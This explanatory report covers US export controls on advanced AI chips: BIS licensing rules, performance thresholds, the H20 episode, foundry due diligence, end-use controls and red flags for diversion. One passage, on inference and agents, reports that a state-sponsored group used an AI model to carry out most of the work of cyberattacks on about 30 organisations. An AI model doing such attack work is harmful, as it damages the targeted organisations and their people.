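# The grey zone in AI chip export controls: mixed-use chips, unclear end users, cloud access and resale

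## How the chip rules work and where they leave doubt

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, chiefly to keep them from China's military and intelligence services. The rules block some sales almost completely and leave others unrestricted. The grey zone between them consists of transactions whose legality depends on facts that the seller, and often the government, cannot easily establish, such as who owns the buyer, what the buyer will run on the chips, who rents time on them, or where they go after the first sale.

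The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export rules and grants licences under them. The rules belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority and lets it change the rules without first publishing a draft for comment. BIS has changed the chip controls every year since 2022, usually through an "interim final rule", which takes effect while BIS is still collecting comments on it.

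Here, an advanced AI chip is one that meets the thresholds in entry 3A090 of the US control list, such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. Entry 4A090 covers servers that contain such chips.

### Why American rules reach chips made abroad

American companies design many of these chips and have them made in Taiwan, so controls applied only at American ports would miss most of them. The EAR therefore apply to the item itself. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the regulations that explains how to apply the rest, lists three ways an item outside the United States can fall under US rules. It may be of American origin. It may be foreign-made but contain more than a set minimum of controlled American content. Or it may be the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that itself depends on them. Chipmakers around the world use American design software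 and production tools, so the direct-product test covers most advanced chips wherever they are made.

BIS has widened that test. It first applied to chips bound for a short list of destinations, and since January 2025 it has applied to chips bound for any destination. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the rule that had introduced this worldwide scope but kept the scope itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster called this a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

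The controls also continue to apply after the first sale. If a distributor in Singapore ships a server on to Indonesia, that is a reexport, and if it sells the server to another company in Singapore, that is an in-country transfer. Either can need its own US licence, even if no American company is involved.

### Four questions about every sale

BIS tells exporters to start from the facts of the transaction: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? (The official list has a fifth question, "What else do they do?", which concerns things like financing or freight forwarding for weapons projects.)

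The exporter finds the item's place on the control list or asks BIS to classify it, which BIS must do. A classification mistake does not excuse selling without a required licence. Classifying a chip is mostly arithmetic on its technical specifications, chiefly total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The destination is the country where the item ends up, which may differ from the one on the first shipping label. The user may be on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign companies and organisations, or may be a company whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a restricted country. Some uses, such as developing missiles or working for certain military intelligence services, need a licence almost regardless of the country.

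A seller can measure a chip and look up a country, but must rely on others to learn who is behind the buyer and what the buyer will do later. Most of the grey zone comes from these two questions. Sellers cannot ignore them, because the EAR forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

If the answers show that a licence is required, the exporter checks for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet certain conditions. If there isn't one, it applies for a licence.

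### Training and inference

For an AI chip, the question about use is mostly about two activities, training and inference. An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations, and its results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by repeatedly feeding it large amounts of data, evaluating its outputs and adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer when someone enters a question or an image.

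BIS gave much the same account in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, and built a policy on it. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where large clusters go has some control over who can train such models. The earlier chip rules rested instead on the judgment that military and intelligence services in certain countries could make use of even small numbers of chips. Both arguments still matter, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same shipment. A shipment too small to train a leading model might be harmless under the first argument and worrying under the second. The same hardware can do both jobs, so the type of chip does not settle the matter.

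### How officials decide an application

A licence requirement lets officials approve or refuse an export, rather than banning it outright. BIS publishes in advance the policy they will apply to each class of application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless there is strong reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless there is strong reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. BIS shares these decisions with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

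In January 2026, BIS changed its license review policy for one class of chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covered the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips already on sale in the United States. Applications to send them from the United States to users in China or Macau moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter had to certify, among other things, that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American customers, that the buyer would screen its remote users, and that an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment.

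The same chip still faced a presumption of denial if it went to China from a third country rather than from the United States, or to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. So an application to ship H200s from California to a firm in Shanghai would be judged on its merits, while an application to ship them to that firm's data centre in Malaysia would start out as a probable refusal.

These policies affect whether companies apply in the first place. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the January change because it reasoned that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. But it also called the new policy "discretionary", meaning that an exporter that meets every condition gets a review but may still be refused.

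### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first of the chip rules, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS cited weapons design, military modernisation and mass surveillance as its reasons.

A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rewrote the technical limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It now covered Macau, all arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China, Russia and Iran) and two further groups, D:1 and D:4, which BIS maintains for national-security and missile-technology reasons. Close partners of the United States within those groups stayed exempt. The 2023 rule also required a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world to a firm if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an arms-embargoed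 country or Macau. Without that requirement, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in a country outside the controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the strongest chips to any destination, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under control for the first time. Commentators, including the think tank Brookings in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, described the rule's country groups as three tiers. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, matched the tiers to review policies, with a presumption of approval for Tier 1 and a policy for Tier 2 that depended on how much of its quota a country had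 used.

| Commentators' name | Countries | Treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Generally no licence for local companies that certified compliance with set conditions | No licence requirement based on destination |
| Tier 2 | All countries outside the other two tiers | Small orders with notice to BIS; larger ones within a national allocation; more for data centres that BIS had validated | Licence requirement for countries in groups D:1 and D:4 (close partners aside) and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion in those five for US-headquartered companies; none by destination for the rest |
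| Tier 3 | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | No change to the strict rules already in force | Licence requirement, which also follows companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there |

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the BIS statement *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS's head, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The statement also promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months before it was repealed, and was still there when the January 2026 change for the H200 was made.

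The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 as part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule. Its main purpose is to require a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. From 2009 until then, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as treating remote access more like physical shipment. The official text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology, but the chips it refers to are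 the same. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

People in the industry still use the term "Tier 3", but that category is no longer in force. The current category covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It dates from October 2023, before the tier was introduced. It is wider in one respect, because Tier 3 was defined by place, while the headquarters test also covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, wherever that subsidiary builds its data centres.

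### Three kinds of doubt

People who call a chip sale uncertain can mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Some of the doubt is about what a rule means. After May 2025, for example, exporters could not be sure whether they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre outside China. The October 2023 rule had plainly required one. For the strongest chips, however, the AI Diffusion Rule had since absorbed that rule into a worldwide licence requirement, and BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, BIS set a policy for reviewing licence applications for exactly these sales, which implied that exporters still needed a licence. But the question stayed open in practice until about a year after the original announcement, when the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce the older requirement.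 The news outlet NTD reported in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported in the meantime.

Doubt of this sort is in principle the easiest to remove, because BIS can publish a clarification, but this does not always work. When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but simplified the chip definition anyway. The remote access rule has settled the question about Chinese companies' foreign data centres, since BIS now states the licence requirement as existing law. But it has also opened a new argument about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster called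 BIS's assertions on this point "contestable".

A second kind of doubt is about the facts. An exporter may know what the rule requires and still be unable to tell whether the new cloud company in Kuala Lumpur ordering 500 servers is independent or belongs to a parent in Shenzhen. The exporter needs ownership records, site visits, or a way to confirm later that the servers are where the buyer promised to put them, and clearer rules from BIS would not provide these.

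Smuggling mostly raises doubts about facts. The central rule is clear, although public discussion often treats smuggling as a sign that the rules are vague. Sending an advanced AI chip to China without the required licence is a violation, even if the shipment uses a false customer name or passes through a third country. But the exporter and the government do not know where the chip went or who arranged it. Whether an exporter whose product turns up in Shenzhen was deceived or chose not to look is also a question of fact, although the law has to define how much a seller must notice.

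The remaining doubt is about how officials will use their discretion. An exporter can meet every January 2026 condition for selling H200s to a Chinese buyer, with a clear rule and fully documented facts, and still not know whether officials will grant the licence. A record of past decisions would make the outcome easier to predict, as would a rule that left officials less to decide. Better drafting or investigation would not help much.

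One kind of doubt can also turn into another, and regulators sometimes make this happen on purpose. When BIS added its licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it cited an unacceptable risk of diversion, meaning the risk that chips would move on to unauthorised users or places. The requirement does not resolve this doubt about facts, but it moves the judgment from the seller to the government, which can ask for more evidence and may have intelligence that no seller has. An honest buyer in Jakarta who previously had to satisfy only the exporter must now also wait for officials in Washington.

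## Chips that can both train and run models

Training and inference can share hardware because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. No part of an AI chip works only for one of them. Amazon named its Trainium chips for training, for example, and also uses them to run customers' finished models. But the two jobs strain different parts of the hardware, so a chip can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

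### What limits each job

Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, while inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Both can also depend on interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links to other chips.

A model with 70 billion weights fills 70 gigabytes if each weight occupies one byte. Training it on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations per weight, or 420 billion in all. Nvidia's H200 can perform at most 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, enough to train on about 2,350 tokens a second. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia built for China, peaks at 148 trillion, enough for about 350 tokens a second.

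The H20 ranks higher for inference than for training. A finished model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. The H200's memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second (GB/s), enough for about 69 tokens a second. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, enough for about 57. The H20 therefore generates tokens at more than 80% of the H200's speed, despite having only 15% of its arithmetic speed. It is also faster at this than the H100, the H200's predecessor and for years a standard training chip, because the H100's memory delivers only about 3,350 GB/s.

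These figures are upper limits for a single user. A busy server handles many users at once and fetches the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. Reading a long prompt also takes a lot of arithmetic, because the chip processes all its tokens together. The H20's advantage therefore depends on how many users it serves at once and how long their prompts are.

Links between chips matter most in large training runs, where thousands of chips have to combine their results after every step and sit idle when the links are slow. Running a model too big for one chip also requires links, but often only among the chips in one server.

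### The formulas and thresholds

BIS classifies chips by two numbers, total processing performance and performance density:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

Performance density = TPP ÷ (area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiply-and-add step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include this doubling already, so the score is usually just trillions of operations per second times bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

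Performance density is there to stop a buyer from getting round the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips. The thresholds date from October 2023:

| Paragraph of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

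The H20's TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold. The chip therefore falls outside 3A090, though a TPP of 2,400 would have put it under 3A090.b.

The table below compares it with other chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications. The last column uses the two limits that BIS added in January 2026, a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

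| Chip | Sum | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Entry 3A090 | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Outside | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3A090.a | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 × 16 | 20,918 | 6,000 | 3A090.a | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 3A090.a | Above both |

Neither of the 2023 formulas includes memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between chips. A designer could therefore reduce a chip's arithmetic speed until the chip met the limits and leave everything else unchanged.

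### The H20 from 2023 to 2025

Nvidia had already done something similar under the 2022 rule, which covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with links of at least 600 GB/s. The company designed the A800 and H800 for China, keeping the arithmetic speed of its best chips but slowing the links to 400 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later learned that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted the thresholds above.

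Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20. The company took the H100's silicon, disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, kept the fast links and fitted more memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80). The H20 met the limits and suited inference well. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers in 2024 and early 2025.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's comparable MI308 came under the same requirement. BIS used its power to impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly and did not amend entry 3A090, so the published thresholds still did not cover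 the H20.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of them, and it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

In July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that it would grant licences. In August, President Trump confirmed an arrangement for Nvidia and AMD to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and BIS began issuing licences. By then the Chinese authorities had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and were discouraging Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

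The H20's specifications stayed the same throughout, but its export treatment changed twice, first in April when US officials reassessed its memory and links, and again in July when they reconsidered their policy.

### What the January 2026 limits concede

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory, and BIS counts both memory inside the chip's package and memory mounted separately on the board. Exporters must include any memory connection they leave out of this total in the figure for interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot hide bandwidth by relabelling it.

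The exporter must also declare the interconnect bandwidth, and an American laboratory checks it, but BIS set no limit on it. The rule also does not bring back the H20 letter's combined measure of memory and interconnect.

With the second limit, BIS concedes that arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to what a chip can do in inference. But BIS set that limit so high that the H20 could gain 60% in memory bandwidth and still pass. The MI325X falls under the TPP limit by less than half a percent, which suggests that BIS set the limits to fit particular products. In effect, they separate one generation of chips from the next, since the B200 exceeds both.

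A policy meant to allow inference but prevent training would instead keep the TPP limit low and tolerate fast memory, as the 2023 thresholds did by accident. The H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20 and is a strong training chip. BIS evidently expected Chinese buyers to train on it, because one of the export conditions restricts who may receive weights trained on the chips.

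### Gaming and workstation cards

Gaming chips render graphics with much the same arithmetic that AI uses, and the fastest exceed the 3A090 thresholds. To avoid controlling ordinary consumer goods, BIS exempts a chip if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800.

This test can classify the same chip design in two ways. Nvidia uses a design called AD104, which measures about 294 square millimetres, in both the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070, a gaming card. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 has a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of about 6.3, which would also put it under 3A090.a, but it is excluded because it is a gaming card.

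The exemption does not cover chips with a TPP above 4,800, whatever use the maker intended. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an exception for cards like this and for chips under 3A090.b. The exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, allowed some sales to China after advance notice to the bureau. Nvidia instead built the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 4,700. For professional workstations, it sold the RTX 5880 Ada (about 4,400) in China in place of the RTX 6000 Ada (about 5,800).

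The "designed or marketed" test depends on the maker's conduct, although the security concern is how buyers use the chips. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software forbids use in data centres, which supports its account of what the cards are for, but a buyer in China can ignore the terms. Soon after the 2023 rule, news outlets reported that Chinese workshops were moving the processors from RTX 4090 cards onto new boards with cooling suited to servers.

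Such cards are a poor but usable substitute for an H200. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory with about 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth, and it lacks Nvidia's fast links between chips. A large model has to be split across several cards that exchange data slowly. This seriously hampers training but is less of a problem for running small or medium-sized models. BIS wrote the exemption for gamers, but it leaves training more restricted than inference.

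### When a foundry does not know what a chip is for

Nvidia knows what its chips can do, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not. BIS set out the difficulties in its 2025 foundry rule. A customer's contract can forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file, a chip's performance is hard to work out. The foundry also produces bare pieces of silicon, called dies, and another company may then package several modest dies together into one powerful chip.

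The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds, so a dishonest customer could avoid suspicion by ordering chips just below the transistor threshold. In 2024 analysts found a die from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI processor sold by Huawei, a company TSMC was not allowed to supply. TSMC traced the die to an order from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

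The same month BIS reversed the default. If a foundry or packaging company ships a logic chip made with "16/14 nanometre" technology or anything finer, which includes most modern processors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs under 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The company then needs a licence wherever 3A090.a chips need one, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

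- **The designer is approved or authorised.** BIS vets approved designers and publishes their names. The original list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers are companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, without a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, whose details and orders the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself,** outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
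- **An approved packaging company does the packaging** and gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors and passes. Two such dies in one package count as 50 billion, so the presumption still applies. The measure is crude because a transistor count is a poor guide to what a chip does, but the foundry can verify it without trusting the customer.

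In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options. Morrison Foerster explained that the result now depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Korean trade reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that if either place is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, only the designer's own status helps, and a transistor count no longer does, whoever attests to it. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass.

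An honest start-up in Penang, Malaysia, might want a Taiwanese foundry to make a 20-billion-transistor chip for security cameras. Until November, the foundry could overcome the presumption by counting the chip's transistors. Now the start-up needs approval from BIS, because Malaysia is not among the partner countries whose designers can be authorised.

Chinese designers of ordinary products are worse off. In 2025 Xiaomi introduced a phone processor with about 19 billion transistors, which TSMC manufactures. If this reading of the new text is right, TSMC can no longer clear such a chip by its transistor count. BIS also does not accept companies with Chinese parents as approved designers, so the only remaining option would be to apply for a licence.

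The authorised status of chip designers in partner countries was to become temporary in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this to 31 December 2026, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorised for only 180 days after applying for approval.

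### Whether inference chips matter less for security

The case for looser controls on inference chips starts from the reasoning behind the AI Diffusion Rule, which is that controlling large clusters limits who can train a leading model. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and most of that work serves ordinary customers, such as office workers and online shoppers. China also makes chips that can run models, and if Huawei can meet the same demand, refusing to sell the H20 costs American companies revenue and changes little in China.

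That argument was easier to make when developers trained a model once, mostly on text from the internet, and then ran it. Newer training methods involve a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference to attempt many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model this way, generating 16 answers to each question at every step. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, which previously took most of the computing power.

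One cluster can produce the attempts while another adjusts the weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model with 32 billion weights, by collecting attempts from computers around the world and adjusting the weights on separate machines. So a developer could use H20s to produce attempts and save its few fast training chips for adjusting the weights.

A chip that only runs models can also help make new ones by producing synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own models, and trained several smaller models on them. The smaller models became much better at reasoning without reinforcement learning of their own.

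Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also weaken the argument. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers rented inference from an American company instead of training a model, and the company noticed and shut them out. With their own chips and a capable open model, they could have run a similar campaign without a provider monitoring them. The number of agents a group can run at once also depends on how much inference hardware it has, so the number of chips matters even if each one has modest performance.

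The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved towards this view. Its 2023 rule already mentioned China's "development and deployment" of AI models. In November 2026, BIS justified new controls by citing the danger of computing power that can "train and run" advanced models for uses such as cyber-espionage and weapons design. It exempted commercial recommender systems, defining harmless work by its purpose, but left most other inference under the controls.

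People who favour sales can accept much of this. R1's reinforcement learning ran on only 512 H800s, so denying China the H20 would not have prevented it. Their main argument is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding its best chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei, and that China's military would not rely on American chips that the US government could cut off.

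The evidence that sales keep China dependent on American chips is weak so far. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term and do not appear to have slowed China's drive to build its own chips. IST added that Beijing can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on buying Chinese chips. The H20 fits that account, since orders dried up when Chinese officials objected, just after Washington had allowed sales again. The distinction between training and inference does not help the case for selling the H200, because IST objects to those exports on the grounds that the chip is good for training. A defence of the sales has to rest on dependence, revenue or the chip's age.

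## Unclear end uses and what a seller must know

A chip's specifications do not show what its buyer will do with it, so the EAR also restrict certain uses. Under these end-use controls, a seller needs a licence if it knows that an item will be used for a specified purpose, even if it could otherwise send the same item to the same buyer without one.

Nvidia sells the RTX 5880 Ada workstation card in China because it falls outside entry 3A090. An American distributor can normally ship one to Wuhan without a licence, since neither the item nor the destination requires one. The distributor would need a licence if the buyer were on the Entity List, because of who the user is. It would also need one if it knew that an unlisted buyer wanted the card to design a missile, because of the purpose alone.

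An honest mistake about a chip's classification is no defence, but end-use controls mostly apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or when BIS has told it that it needs a licence. Whether they apply therefore often depends on what counts as knowledge and how thoroughly a seller has to check.

### The restricted uses

These are the end-use controls that matter most for AI chips:

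| Use | Where the control applies | Goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and missiles that could carry them | Nearly worldwide | Everything under the EAR |
| Military use, or any use by a military user | A short list of countries, including China and Russia | For China, a list that includes ordinary processors and computers |
| Military intelligence | A slightly longer list, which adds Iran and North Korea | Everything under the EAR |
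| Supercomputers | Machines in, or bound for, arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Chips and computers, including many outside 3A090 and 4A090 |
| Large amounts of computing power for companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Data centres anywhere | Advanced AI chips and servers |

An exporter sending H200s to China already needs a licence, so for those sales the end-use controls mainly affect whether officials will grant it. The January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to certify that no end-use or end-user control prohibits the transaction. The controls matter more for weaker chips, which sellers can often send to China without a licence, and for advanced chips going to countries such as Norway, where the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement.

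Military end use covers building an item into military equipment and anything that supports the development, production, operation or repair of such equipment. Military users include the armed forces, national police and any organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses, which can include a university or a software company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the supercomputer control in October 2022, initially only for machines in China or bound for China. The bureau cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces as well.

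The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) and fits into 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 server racks. The H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,550 of them make a supercomputer. Until April 2025, a seller could generally send H20s to a Chinese company without a licence, unless it knew they would go into a supercomputer. A buyer who ordered 500 from each of nine or ten distributors might have given none of them reason to know that the chips would be combined into one.

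### The May 2025 statement on training models

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement about training AI models for companies with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. It created no new control. BIS was explaining how the existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to three activities:

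- supplying advanced AI chips to a foreign cloud company that will train models for such a customer;
- switching chips that a cloud company already owns to that work;
- helping with the training, if the helper is an American person or company.

A party needed a licence if it knew the finished model would serve a weapons programme or a military intelligence service. A cloud company in Singapore could therefore still train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer. But it took a risk if it trained a large model for a Chinese customer without finding out what the model was for.

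The duties come from the sections of the EAR behind the statement, and those sections remain in force. It is less clear whether BIS still treats the statement as current guidance, because its summary of the November 2026 remote access rule neither repeats nor withdraws the statement.

In practice, the newer rule covers much of what the older controls cover, because it requires a licence for large jobs whatever the model is for. The older controls matter mostly for jobs below the newer rule's threshold, which is equal to about 758 H200s. For example, a military intelligence service could use 500 H200s to adapt an existing open model to its own needs, and a seller that knew of the plan would still need a licence under the older controls.

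### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes both knowing that it exists or is substantially certain to occur and having "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of "knowledge" under this definition.

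A seller can have knowledge without direct proof, such as a contract with a missile laboratory, but suspicion alone is not enough, since almost any buyer of AI chips might misuse them. BIS has never put a number on "high probability". In 2004 it proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not", judged from the standpoint of a reasonable person, and to add a safe harbour for companies that followed set steps. It never adopted the proposal.

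BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains when a seller must inquire about an unclear use. The seller first looks for red flags, meaning anything abnormal that suggests an improper use, user or destination. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the customer has told it without investigating further. If it finds one, it has to inquire and then reconsider everything it knows. The sale can go ahead if the explanation is satisfactory; otherwise, the seller should either drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, usually in a licence application.

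BIS notes that this guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. The pressure on sellers comes from the definition of knowledge in the EAR, because a seller that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag gives investigators evidence of conscious disregard.

The guidance also warns companies against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to discuss end uses with customers. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company. Suppose the new cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, ordering 500 servers, tells a distributor's engineer that a team in Shenzhen will run the cluster. The distributor cannot later argue that its compliance department did not know.

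### Red flags for AI chips

The general list of red flags is old and fairly intuitive. It includes customers who are evasive about the end use, decline routine installation, or name a freight forwarder as the final destination. It also includes orders that do not suit the buyer's business, and the guidance gives the example of a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers.

BIS has since added signs specific to the semiconductor trade, including eight in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), most of them about chipmaking. One applies when a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List, especially if the seller used to supply that company with similar goods.

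In May 2025, BIS published a separate list of warning signs for advanced AI chips, in response to diversion schemes it had identified. The signs include a buyer that entered the market only after the October 2022 controls, a seller that cannot establish where the servers will be installed, and a data centre that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and floor space.

The last of these is useful because a seller can check it with arithmetic. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 500 servers for Kuala Lumpur need about 5.1 megawatts, before cooling. If the building's electricity connection supplies only 2 megawatts, most of those servers will not run there. The buyer may have an innocent explanation, such as a second site or a grid upgrade due in the spring, but the seller should see the lease or the electricity contract before shipping.

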